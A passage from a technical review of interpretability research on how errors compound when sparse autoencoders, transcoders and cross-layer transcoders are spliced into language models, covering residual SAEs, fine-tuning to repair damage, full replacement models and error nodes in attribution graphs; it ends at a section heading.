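1. For each pair of neighbouring layers in the set, fit a linear map plus a constant that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, $x_{m+1} \approx A_m x_m + c_m$. The fit uses 500,000 tokens and a penalty on large coefficients.
2. Subtract the prediction and keep the remainder, $u_{m+1} = x_{m+1} - (A_m x_m + c_m)$. At the first layer in the set, subtract only the mean activation.
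3. Scale the remainders to a common size and train a separate SAE on each. No gradient passes from one SAE to another.
4. To reconstruct an activation, apply the map to the previous layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output:

$$\hat{x}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{x}_m + c_m + \hat{u}_{m+1}$$

In an online run, the ReSAE at layer $m+1$ receives an altered activation $\tilde{x}_{m+1}$ and subtracts $A_m\hat{x}_m + c_m$, computed from the reconstruction already written at layer $m$. If the earlier splice changed the stream mainly as the linear map predicts, the subtraction removes this change, and the SAE's input stays close to its training data. An ordinary SAE would have to encode the whole altered activation.

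For Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the stack covers layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. Each dictionary has 65,536 features and was trained on 500 million tokens, with 40, 80, 160 or 320 active features per token ($k$). Poduval and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with the same settings for comparison.

The ordinary SAEs explained more of the activation's variance at every $k$, 82% to 90% against 78% to 86%. But the teacher-forced loss was lower with ReSAEs at every $k$. With 320 features it was 2.398 nats, 0.138 above the clean loss of 2.260. Online, the ordinary SAEs did better when few features were active, and the ReSAEs did better at 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest that a very sparse code can't hold enough of the remainder, and that the linear maps can't restore what an SAE failed to encode.

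In Gemma 2 9B, they fixed $k$ at 160 and varied the spacing between the dictionaries. All three stacks start at layer 2 and end at layer 26 of 42. The online results favour ReSAEs clearly:

| Measure across the three Gemma stacks | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Online loss increase (nats) | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |
| Factor by which perplexity rises | 4.9–10.7 | 2.1–3.0 |

ReSAEs roughly halve the loss increase but still triple the model's perplexity, which is serious damage. Their teacher-forced loss increase was only 0.026 to 0.058 nats, so even the smallest online increase is more than twelve times the largest teacher-forced one. The ReSAEs encode clean activations well enough to preserve nearly all of the model's predictions, so most of the online damage must come from how the model and the later dictionaries respond to earlier errors.

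### Do ReSAEs have an unfair advantage?

Matching $k$ does not make the comparison between ReSAEs and ordinary SAEs fully even. An ordinary SAE at layer 26 has to rebuild the whole stream from its 160 active features. A ReSAE at the same layer adds its 160 features to a prediction from the previous reconstruction, which contains the features of all the earlier dictionaries.

| Layers in the stack | Number of dictionaries | Active features behind the last ordinary reconstruction | Active features behind the last ReSAE reconstruction |
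|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 | 7 | 160 | 1,120 |
| 2, 8, 14, 20, 26 | 5 | 160 | 800 |
| 2, 10, 18, 26 | 4 | 160 | 640 |

Both stacks use the same total number of active features, so the comparison is fair if only the total matters. But the model's later layers receive only the last reconstruction, which can use four to seven times as many features in a ReSAE stack as in an ordinary one. This matters especially in the teacher-forced test, where the result for an ordinary stack depends only on the quality of its last SAE, while earlier ReSAEs can pass clean information to later ones. An ordinary SAE at layer 26 with 1,120 active features would be a useful control.

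ReSAE features have other advantages that don't depend on the loss. In Pythia, their decoder directions are less alike than those of ordinary SAEs. In the seven-dictionary Gemma stack, the best single feature predicts a text's label with 84.0% accuracy on average, compared with 78.6% for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs in Pythia when Poduval and colleagues tried to delete a misleading attribute from the activations while keeping information about the task. Deleting features from several ReSAEs at once could also remove some of that information.

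### Why the whole can be less than the sum

The ordinary SAEs in Pythia had large negative overinteraction, especially at low $k$. Inserted together, the four SAEs raised the loss by much less than the sum of their separate increases. Poduval and colleagues attribute such interactions to information that several dictionaries share.

Suppose the stream carries the fact that a text is in French, and the SAEs at layers 6, 12 and 18 all fail to encode it. Splicing in each SAE alone raises the loss by 0.3 nats, so the separate increases add up to 0.9. In an online stack, the splice at layer 6 deletes the fact. Unless a later layer recomputes it, the other two SAEs have nothing left to delete, and the stack raises the loss by about 0.3. The overinteraction is −0.6 because the sum counts the same deletion three times.

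The loss can also level off once it is large, because a model that has already lost most of what it needs to predict the next token has less left for another splice to remove. A model that gives equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 nats. A damaged model can do worse by being confidently wrong, but its loss need not rise by the same amount with each splice. This effect should be strongest at low $k$, where the increases from individual splices are largest. None of the Pythia experiments distinguishes this effect from that of shared information.

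If an extra splice never lowers the loss, a stack raises the loss at least as much as its worst member does alone. Overinteraction can then be no lower than minus the sum of the other members' separate increases. With separate increases of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 nats, for example, the minimum is −0.9, and even then the stack raises the loss by 0.5 nats. A large negative value therefore requires dictionaries that do a lot of harm individually.

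Overinteraction close to zero doesn't prove that a stack is good either. At $k = 80$ in Pythia, the ReSAEs' overinteraction was already much closer to zero than that of the ordinary SAEs, but their online loss wasn't yet lower. Their separate increases may also be smaller for a reason unrelated to quality. A ReSAE spliced in alone needs a value for the previous layer, and the published formulas don't specify which value to use when that layer has no dictionary. If the experimenter uses the clean activation, the linear map's input has no reconstruction error, so the separate increase shrinks and overinteraction becomes less negative.

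### Why it can also be more than the sum

In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rises as more SAEs are spliced in, though not steadily. Chen and colleagues inserted between 1 and 15 TopK SAEs, spaced as far apart as possible. With three SAEs, at layers 10, 20 and 30, the total loss was 3.55 nats. With five, at every sixth layer from 6 to 30, it was almost 10 nats, not far below the 11.8 nats of a model that guesses uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens. With seven, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, it was 7.83 nats.

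Splicing in five SAEs raised the loss more than splicing in seven, so the number of dictionaries doesn't determine the loss on its own. The five-SAE stack includes layer 30, near the end of the model, while the seven-SAE stack stops at layer 28. Layer 30 can't be the whole explanation, because the three-SAE stack also includes it and raised the loss far less than either. Comparing a stack with a larger one that contains it would show the effect of adding dictionaries more clearly.

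These are total losses, but we can estimate a rough lower limit on the increase. The three-SAE model reached a loss of 2.45 nats after some fine-tuning, and the clean model's loss is presumably no higher. If so, the seven SAEs raise the loss by at least 5.4 nats. For comparison, the dictionaries that He and colleagues trained on the same model raise the loss by at most about 0.54 nats at layer 23. Seven dictionaries that each raised the loss by that much would add about 3.8 nats if their increases were additive.

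The gap suggests that in Llama, unlike in Pythia, splicing in several SAEs together raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate increases. This is not conclusive, because the two groups may have used different dictionaries and the separate increase at layer 28 may be well above 0.54. But this pattern would arise if errors from earlier SAEs were large enough to push the inputs of later ones far outside their training data. Each later SAE would then distort the activation further, and together the SAEs would lose information that none of them loses alone.

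### Do neighbouring dictionaries miss the same things?

Whether errors reinforce one another depends partly on how closely they are related, and SAE errors are far from random. In Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the original activation explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also tended to have high errors on the same tokens.

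They then looked for links between dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They took the three terms that sum to the residual stream there (the stream one layer earlier, the attention output and the MLP output) and reconstructed each with its own SAE, which had 16,000 features with about 60 active. They used each reconstruction to predict the error of the residual-stream SAE at layer 20. The reconstructions explained 6% to 10% of the total error, and 4% to 14% of the error that no linear map of the layer-20 activation could predict.

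The errors are therefore not independent of what neighbouring dictionaries encode, although most of the error remains unexplained. The experiment doesn't directly test the assumption behind the 0.26 in the 26-layer example. A direct test would pass one dictionary's error through the layers between it and a later dictionary, then compare the result with the later dictionary's error.

There is still reason to expect SAE errors at different layers of the residual stream to be related. Poduval and colleagues found that a linear map from one layer's activations explains much of the variance in a later layer's, but less when the layers are further apart. If part of each SAE's error is a linear function of the activation, and activations at neighbouring layers are nearly linear functions of each other, the errors at those layers probably overlap.

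Overlap between what the dictionaries omit has opposite effects at different sites. If two SAEs in the residual stream omit the same component, the splice at the earlier layer removes it and leaves little for the later one to remove, so the overinteraction tends to be negative. If two dictionaries at MLP outputs both leave out 10% of what their layers add along some direction, both omissions remain in the stream and add up to an error twice as long. By the quadratic approximation, the pair then raises the loss by four times as much as one dictionary would, so the overinteraction is positive. Results from residual-stream stacks are therefore a poor guide to MLP stacks.

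### Fitting the dictionaries and the model to each other

Much of the damage from a stack turns out to be repairable. Chen and colleagues kept the SAEs in Llama fixed and adapted the model around them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices,

$$W' = W + BA$$

so that training has to adjust only the few numbers in $B$ and $A$. All the SAEs in a stack were in place during training. The total loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. The adapted model with three SAEs predicted text better than the original model did with one.

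Adaptation removed at least 64% of the loss increase from inserting seven SAEs, whatever the clean loss is. So that much of the increase did not come from losing information that the SAEs were unable to carry. The adapted layers may have learned to make better use of distorted activations. A layer between two splices may also have learned to produce activations that are easier for the next SAE to encode.

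The drawback is that the adapted model is no longer the one the dictionaries were meant to explain. A small change to the weights can alter how the model computes its predictions while leaving the predictions almost the same.

One alternative is to adapt the dictionaries. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then added the KL divergence from the original model's predictions to the objective for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the loss increase by 20% to 50% with little extra compute. LoRA and simple linear adapters gave similar gains, but the gains didn't add up when the methods were combined. Karvonen concludes that the methods probably all correct the same source of error.

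That source may not explain all of the added loss in a stack, since LoRA removed a larger share of the increase from seven SAEs than any of these methods did in his tests. LoRA's extra gain could come from training with all the SAEs in place, which lets each part of the model adapt to the altered activations it will receive. This could be tested directly by fine-tuning a whole stack of dictionaries on the model's output with the model's weights frozen.

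Lai and Heimersheim went further and trained the model and its SAEs together from the start. Their model was a tiny GPT-2 with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, trained to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. SAEs sat before and after every block, and the model's training objective included their losses. They then discarded these SAEs and trained new ones on the finished model. When the new SAEs were spliced in at every layer, the loss generally rose less than in a normally trained model with the same total number of active features. However, the model overfitted its small training text, and training this way takes considerably more computation. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, they thought it might be necessary to fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

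## How much of a model survives when every MLP layer is replaced?

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in March 2025 that an 18-layer language model keeps its top prediction on half of a set of prompts when a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces every MLP. The prompts were chosen to exclude the model's most confident predictions. A simpler replacement, tested in 2026, keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP and adjusts their output with a trained linear map. It stays closer to the original model's predictions than transcoders do, though its training may account for some of the advantage. An image generator with 32 of its MLPs replaced still draws roughly the right scene but gets fine detail wrong.

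### What runs in a replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues train a CLT to predict all of a model's MLP outputs, then run the model with those predictions in place of the real outputs. The attention layers keep their own weights but recompute their attention patterns from the altered residual stream, and nothing corrects the prediction errors along the way. As in any online stack, every encoder after the first receives a residual stream changed by earlier predictions, although the CLT was trained only on activations from the unmodified model.

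At each layer $\ell$, the CLT computes a sparse code $a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$ from the residual stream $x^{\ell}$. It then predicts the layer's MLP output as $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$, using the codes from that layer and all earlier ones.

Training minimizes the squared errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

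$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is one long vector made by joining the output directions of feature $i$ for every layer it writes to, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an active feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, however many layers it writes to. Ten features that did the same job at ten layers could add as much as $10\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors a CLT that detects something once and reuses that feature across layers.

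### Why writing to later layers might limit the build-up of error

Let $\tilde{x}$ be the residual stream in the replacement model and $x$ the stream in the original. The error in the CLT's prediction at layer $\ell$ then has two parts:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}(\tilde{x}) - y^{\ell} = \left[\hat{y}^{\ell}(x) - y^{\ell}\right] + \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\left[a^{\ell'}(\tilde{x}^{\ell'}) - a^{\ell'}(x^{\ell'})\right]$$

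The first bracket is the reconstruction error on clean activations. The sum is the extra error caused by features responding to altered inputs.

For an ordinary transcoder, the sum has only one term, from the layer's own encoder. Late in the model, that encoder reads a stream that contains the errors of every earlier layer. A CLT's predictions for late layers can come partly from early features, which read a stream with less error. The first set of features reads a stream with no error, because no replacement comes before it.

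Suppose altered inputs distort the contribution of layer-2 features by 2% and that of layer-16 features by 20%. An ordinary transcoder at layer 16 would have 20% distortion. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that took half of its layer-16 prediction from layer 2 and half from layer 16 would have at most 11%.

The same design could also make errors worse. If an early feature fails to activate, its contribution is missing from every later layer it writes to. These omissions may point in similar directions and so add up faster than unrelated errors would. Comparing teacher-forced and online runs for both kinds of transcoder would show which effect is larger, which online runs alone can't do.

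### What the 50% figure measures

The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features in total for this model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Typically, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token position.

The test prompts for the replacement models were drawn at random from an open dataset of text like that used in pretraining, then limited to those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of these prompts.

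Since the original model is right on all of these prompts, every disagreement is a mistake, and accuracy on this set falls from 100% to 50%. The confidence limit makes the test harder, but requiring a correct prediction probably makes it easier, since the original model's wrong guesses may often be near-ties that a small disturbance can change. Over all tokens in ordinary text, agreement would probably be above 50%, but we can't tell from the published figure by how much.

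The test also covers only one token at a time. If two models had an independent 50% chance of agreeing on each uncertain token, they would agree on five in a row only about 3% of the time. A replacement model writing a paragraph on its own could soon produce different text from the original model, even if each of its choices were reasonable.

A score of 50% is hard to judge without knowing what a smaller language model would get on the same prompts. A small model also makes the same prediction as a large one on many tokens, because both have learned to predict text. The score measures how much of the original model's behaviour survives, but some of that behaviour is common to any competent model.

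Agreement rises with the number of features, and CLTs do better than ordinary per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features, though the CLTs have many more parameters. For 17 layers, ordinary transcoders need 17 encoder matrices and 17 decoder matrices, while a CLT needs 17 encoders and $17 + 16 + \dots + 1 = 153$ decoders, five times as many matrices in all. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that CLTs take a lot of resources up front and say that ordinary transcoders, or even the MLP's own neurons, can still give useful results.

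The transcoders were also compared with thresholded neurons, a baseline that sets all neuron activations below a cutoff to zero. A high cutoff gives a sparse description of the MLP without any training, and it keeps the strong activations, which tend to be easier to interpret than weak ones. The transcoders beat this baseline on both reconstruction and similarity of predictions.

### Keeping the MLP's own neurons

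The neuron baseline does much better with a small amount of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, whose MLPs compute each neuron's activation as a product of two readings of the input:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up},i} \cdot x)$$

The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' output directions, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only the $k$ activations furthest from zero, where $k$ is 32, 64 or 128, and treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 features, compared with about 262,000 in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer.

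Without training, this works badly in Gemma 3 4B. KL divergence is high, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is above 1, so the pruned layer reconstructs the output worse than a constant mean would. This is probably because Gemma 3 normalizes each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

A simplified calculation shows how normalization could do this. Suppose the full output has length 1 and mean zero, and pruning removes a part at right angles to what remains. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the pruned and full outputs, the squared error is $1 - c^2$, which can't exceed 1. Normalization stretches the pruned vector back to length 1, which makes the squared error $2 - 2c$. With $c = 0.4$, the squared error rises from 0.84 to 1.2.

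Shabalin and Piotrowski correct the pruned output $y$ in three ways, each adding to the one before:

- A linear map, $\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$, which starts as the identity, so that at first it changes nothing.
- A skip term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, computed directly from the layer's input.
- A further linear contribution for each active neuron, with separate weights for its positive and negative sides.

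The linear map alone brings KL divergence below that of transcoders across the model families. The replacement stays sparse because one can fold the map into the neurons' output directions. In Gemma 3 4B, the map adds about 6.6 million parameters per layer.

Neurons compare less well with transcoders on FVU. With only the linear map, their FVU stays above that of transcoders. The extra terms lower it, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. In the main text, these terms close some of the gap, while in an appendix, transcoders fall between neurons with only the linear map and neurons with a skip term. If the appendix is right, neurons with a skip term beat transcoders on both measures.

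Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The extra terms support this to some extent, because they improve reconstruction without further lowering KL divergence. Braun and colleagues also found good predictions with poor reconstruction when they trained SAEs on the model's output.

### How much of the advantage comes from training on KL?

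The comparison is uneven because the linear maps were trained on KL divergence as well as FVU. They could adapt to what matters for the model's predictions over 10,000 training steps, or up to about 160 million tokens of text. The transcoders they were compared with had no matching adjustment.

This difference could be large enough to matter, since brief training on KL greatly reduced the damage from Karvonen's SAEs. Training a whole replacement model on its output can also lead each layer to compensate for the others' errors. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did worse than transcoders before this training and better after it.

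Other experiments in the same paper show that keeping a transcoder's features close to neurons doesn't reliably make it better at preserving predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a transcoder whose features each belong to one neuron and can activate only when that neuron is among the most active. It had slightly lower KL divergence than an ordinary transcoder that started training from the neurons' directions, despite a higher FVU. In a second design, an extra training term pulled each feature towards a combination of a few neurons, which raised both FVU and KL divergence.

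The comparison lacks a simple control, which would add the same linear map to each transcoder's output and train it on the same two losses with the same text. If the transcoders then matched the neurons, the training would explain the KL gap; otherwise, neurons would have a real advantage. So far, the evidence shows that neurons tuned on the model's output can beat transcoders without such tuning.

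The transcoders' larger number of features is still useful for detecting specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single feature and the single neuron that best detected it in Gemma 3 4B. The best feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron's almost never did. But on a broader set of 113 classification tasks, single neurons did as well as single transcoder features or better in all the models tested. A language model judged the neurons' strongest activations about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but found the neurons' weaker activations harder to interpret.

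### How a transcoder responds to altered inputs

A dictionary can reproduce an MLP's output on clean inputs and still respond wrongly when the input changes. This matters in a replacement model, where earlier errors alter nearly every input. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\text{MLP}(x+\delta) \approx \text{MLP}(x) + J\delta, \qquad \hat{y}(x+\delta) \approx \hat{y}(x) + \hat{J}\delta$$

The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of the MLP's first derivatives, and $\hat{J}$ is the same matrix for the transcoder. Even if the two outputs agree exactly at $x$, the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's by $(\hat{J} - J)\delta$ once the input moves by $\delta$.

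A transcoder's Jacobian is easy to compute because it is a sum over the active features, $\hat{J} = \sum_f d_f e_f^\top$, where $d_f$ and $e_f$ are the decoder and encoder directions of feature $f$. Shabalin and Piotrowski flatten this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian into vectors and compute their cosine similarity.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine is about 0.3. For small changes in random directions, this is also the overall correlation between the transcoder's response and the MLP's. Even with the best rescaling, the transcoder would reproduce only about $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the MLP's squared response. The errors in a replacement model aren't random, so the transcoder may match the MLP's response to them better or worse than this.

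Neuron features, the transcoder features that closely resemble a single MLP neuron, match the MLP's Jacobian on their own as well as the whole transcoder does, while the remaining features reach only about 0.05. A feature counts as a neuron feature here if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

The measure doesn't necessarily favour features that copy a neuron, because a feature that combines neurons sensibly could score as well as a copy if all those neurons were active. Suppose the MLP has $n$ equally active neurons with unrelated directions, and one feature combines all $n$. The feature's overlap with the MLP's Jacobian is $n$ times that of a single neuron, but its length is also $n$ times as great, so the cosine is the same.

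Under a slightly looser cutoff of 0.6, neuron features make up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of activations in the same model's low-L0 transcoders about two thirds of the way through the model. They are much less common in early layers, where each neuron may respond to a wider mixture of things.

In late layers, the MLP's most active neurons match the full Jacobian better than a transcoder with the same L0, by 0.1 to 0.2. This could be a second reason why neurons do well on KL divergence. If each layer responds to errors in its input more as the original MLP would, those errors should affect the model's output less. One could test this by replacing a single MLP, which then receives a clean input. If neurons had an advantage only when many layers were replaced, that would support the explanation, provided training was the same in both cases.

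Shabalin and Piotrowski also did a preliminary analysis of two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature resembled a neuron at the layer it reads, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers tested. They suggest that the connections across layers may not be faithful to the original model. These correlations are weak evidence by themselves, because a feature that predicts later MLP outputs need not resemble a neuron in the earlier layer.

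### Results from open CLTs

Anthropic hasn't released its training code, so outside groups have had to build their own. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama CLT has 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, just over a million in all. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

The CLTs explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs (an FVU of 20% to 30%). Draye and colleagues also report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. Both scores come from graphs that trace how a model reaches its output on one prompt, with the reconstruction errors added back. They measure how much of the traced influence passes through features instead of errors. A replacement score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the uncorrected model keeps 80% of its top predictions,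 and it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 50%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a median replacement score of 0.66 for each of two open CLTs. These CLTs had fewer than ten active features per token at the layer where L0 was measured, and the prompts were different, so the lower score doesn't show that they were trained less well. For the per-layer transcoders of Gemma Scope 2, the median falls from 0.62 in the 1B model to 0.56 in the 4B, 0.50 in the 12B and 0.49 in the 27B. Those transcoders all have the same width and a similar L0. A fixed number of features per layer apparently captures less of a larger model, which also has more layers where errors can enter.

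Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a better replacement score, but training became unstable and the results noisy, so they kept using reconstruction error as a proxy. Storage is also a practical limit, because saving the Llama activations for 300 million tokens takes about 20 terabytes. Rounding to 8 bits and compressing can reduce this to about 4 terabytes, but the rounding itself introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error into the activations the CLT is trained on.

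### What if the attention layers were replaced too?

All of these replacement models keep the original attention layers, so much of the computation still happens outside the dictionaries, including the selection of which earlier tokens to use. That selection can also go wrong in an uncorrected model, because attention patterns depend on the altered residual stream.

Splicing SAEs into the attention outputs would probably add less loss than replacing the MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention SAEs that He and colleagues trained each raised the loss far less than their transcoders did. If the increases for the 32,000-feature dictionaries could be summed over 32 layers, the attention SAEs would add between 0.03 and 0.3 nats in total and the transcoders between 0.6 and 10. The increase from inserting many dictionaries at once often differs from the sum of their separate increases, so these totals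 are evidence only for which site adds less loss.

An SAE at the attention output doesn't replace attention, because the original layer still has to run to produce the vector that the SAE compresses. A full substitute would also have to compute where each token should attend, just as a transcoder predicts what an MLP would have computed. Draye and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed when they build their graphs, and they name tracing influence through attention as an important next step.

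### An image generator with 32 MLPs replaced

Replacement also works to some extent outside language models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested it on FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. The model starts from random noise and removes it in four steps, running the same network each time, so errors can build up across steps as well as layers.

FLUX has 57 blocks. The first 19 process text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP, and the streams exchange information through attention. The other 38 process text and image together. Mazur and colleagues replaced both MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks (32 MLPs in total) and left the rest of the model unchanged, so much of the network could still correct or mask the resulting errors.

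Each transcoder has 49,152 features and takes the current denoising step as an extra input. After training, FVU ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 for the image stream and from 0.001 to 0.011 for the text stream. To test the uncorrected replacement model, Mazur and colleagues generated images for 512 prompts and compared the final latents, the compressed representations that the model turns into images.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
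|---|---|---|
| Cosine between original and replacement latents | 0.784 | 0.796 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.479 | 0.431 |

A cosine of 0.784 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees. When they added the transcoders' errors back at the first step, so that in principle only rounding differences remained, the mean cosine was 0.985 and the mean squared difference was 0.025. Without this correction, the mean squared difference between the latents was about 19 times as large. They report no comparison with images from unrelated prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the similarity comes from what all the model's images have in common.

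Ten pairs of images show more clearly what survives. The replacement model keeps the composition, the positions and rough outlines of objects, and the style. Most of the differences are in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues take this as evidence that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, though ten examples without a blind rating are limited support for this.

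Composition may hold up better than fine detail because it depends more on the text stream, where the transcoders are very accurate. In graphs for 20 image features, sources in the text stream carried 90% of the influence at the first denoising step but only 5% at the last, and earlier research on diffusion models found that the first steps settle the composition. Fine detail probably depends more on the image stream, where the transcoders' errors are much larger. Replacing the MLPs of one stream at a time would test this explanation.

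## How do circuit studies account for what the dictionaries miss?

Circuit studies usually add each dictionary's error back in, so on the prompt under study the model's output is exactly the same as without dictionaries, however poor the dictionaries are. Whatever they miss appears in the circuit as error nodes, which researchers can't interpret. In one example from Anthropic, error nodes account for 39% of the influence on the output with a cross-layer transcoder and 63% with ordinary transcoders. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the residual stream's error nodes left the model almost unable to match a verb to its subject, and restoring a small set of later features brought that ability back.

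### Adding the errors back

An uncorrected replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, so a circuit traced in it might explain the wrong computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the same procedure with ordinary transcoders:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save every MLP output, every attention pattern and the number by which each normalization step divides its input.
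2. Give each transcoder its clean input and subtract its prediction from the saved MLP output. The remainder is the error.
3. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus that error, held constant.
4. Fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their saved values.

If $x_p^{\ell}$ is the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$, the replacement is

$$\text{MLP}^{\ell}(x) \;\to\; \hat{y}^{\ell}(x) + \varepsilon_p^{\ell}, \qquad \varepsilon_p^{\ell} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_p^{\ell}) - \hat{y}^{\ell}(x_p^{\ell})$$

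The first layer receives its original input, so its transcoder output and error term add up to the original MLP output. The second layer then receives its original input too, and so on through the last layer. The loss increase on this prompt is therefore zero by construction and isn't evidence that the transcoders are good. It would also be zero with a transcoder that always output zero, because the error term would be the entire MLP output.

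The local replacement model matches the original model only on the prompt that supplied the errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

Freezing the attention patterns and divisors keeps the connections between features linear, so an analyst can trace them. The only nonlinear step left is the one that decides whether a feature is active. The match doesn't require freezing, since the patterns and divisors would come out the same on this prompt anyway.

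The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model has a sizable normalized reconstruction error, about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error is 21.7%, with 235 active features per token. Each replaced layer has one error node at each token position, so a 20-token prompt in the 18-layer model produces 340 error nodes and roughly 1,760 active features.

### A two-layer example

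This example follows one direction in the residual stream of a model with two MLP layers and a single token, ignoring attention and normalization. The embedding contributes 2.0, the first MLP adds 1.0 and the second adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Each transcoder has one active feature, which reads the stream's value in this direction and writes back 0.4 times that value.

| | Original model | Transcoders alone | Transcoders with errors added back |
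|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Added by the first layer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 |
| Stream entering the second layer | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Added by the second layer | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.2 + 0.3 |
| Final value | 4.5 | 3.92 | 4.5 |

Without correction, the first transcoder's shortfall also lowers what the second one writes, from 1.2 to 1.12. Adding the errors back removes both effects.

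In the circuit, the first layer's error node has two outgoing edges, which supply 0.2 of the second feature's input of 3.0 and 0.2 of the final value of 4.5. The second layer's error node supplies 0.3 of the final value. Neither error node has incoming edges, because the local replacement model treats errors as constants, so an analyst can't see what produced them. In the original model, the first MLP computed its whole output of 1.0 from the embedding. The circuit traces 0.8 of that output back to the embedding and shows no source for the other 0.2.

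### Scoring a circuit by its errors

Because the output always matches, Ameisen and colleagues judge these circuits, which they call attribution graphs, by how much of the influence on the output comes from errors. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The result is a matrix $A$, whose rows are the nodes that receive influence and whose columns are the nodes that exert it. The power $A^2$ then gives the influence along paths of two edges, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total over all paths is

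$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of $B$. When the analysis covers several possible next tokens, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

The replacement score is the total influence of the embeddings on the output. Every path traced backwards from the output ends at either an embedding or an error node, so the errors' influence is 1 minus the replacement score.

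The completeness score is more lenient. It averages, over the features and the output, the share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, and it gives more weight to influential nodes:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n I_n\, q_n}{\sum_n I_n}$$

Here $I_n$ is the influence of node $n$ on the output, with 1 for the output itself, and $q_n$ is the share of its direct input that comes from errors. In the two-layer example:

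| Node | Influence on the output | Share of direct input from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 11.1% |
| Second-layer feature | 0.267 | 6.7% |
| First-layer feature | 0.249 | 0% |

This gives a completeness of 0.91. The embedding's total influence, and so the replacement score, is 0.87. Completeness is higher because a path that runs from the output to a feature and then to an error counts partly toward completeness but not toward replacement.

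Because both scores use absolute values, two errors lower them even when their effects on the output cancel exactly.

### Why CLTs score higher

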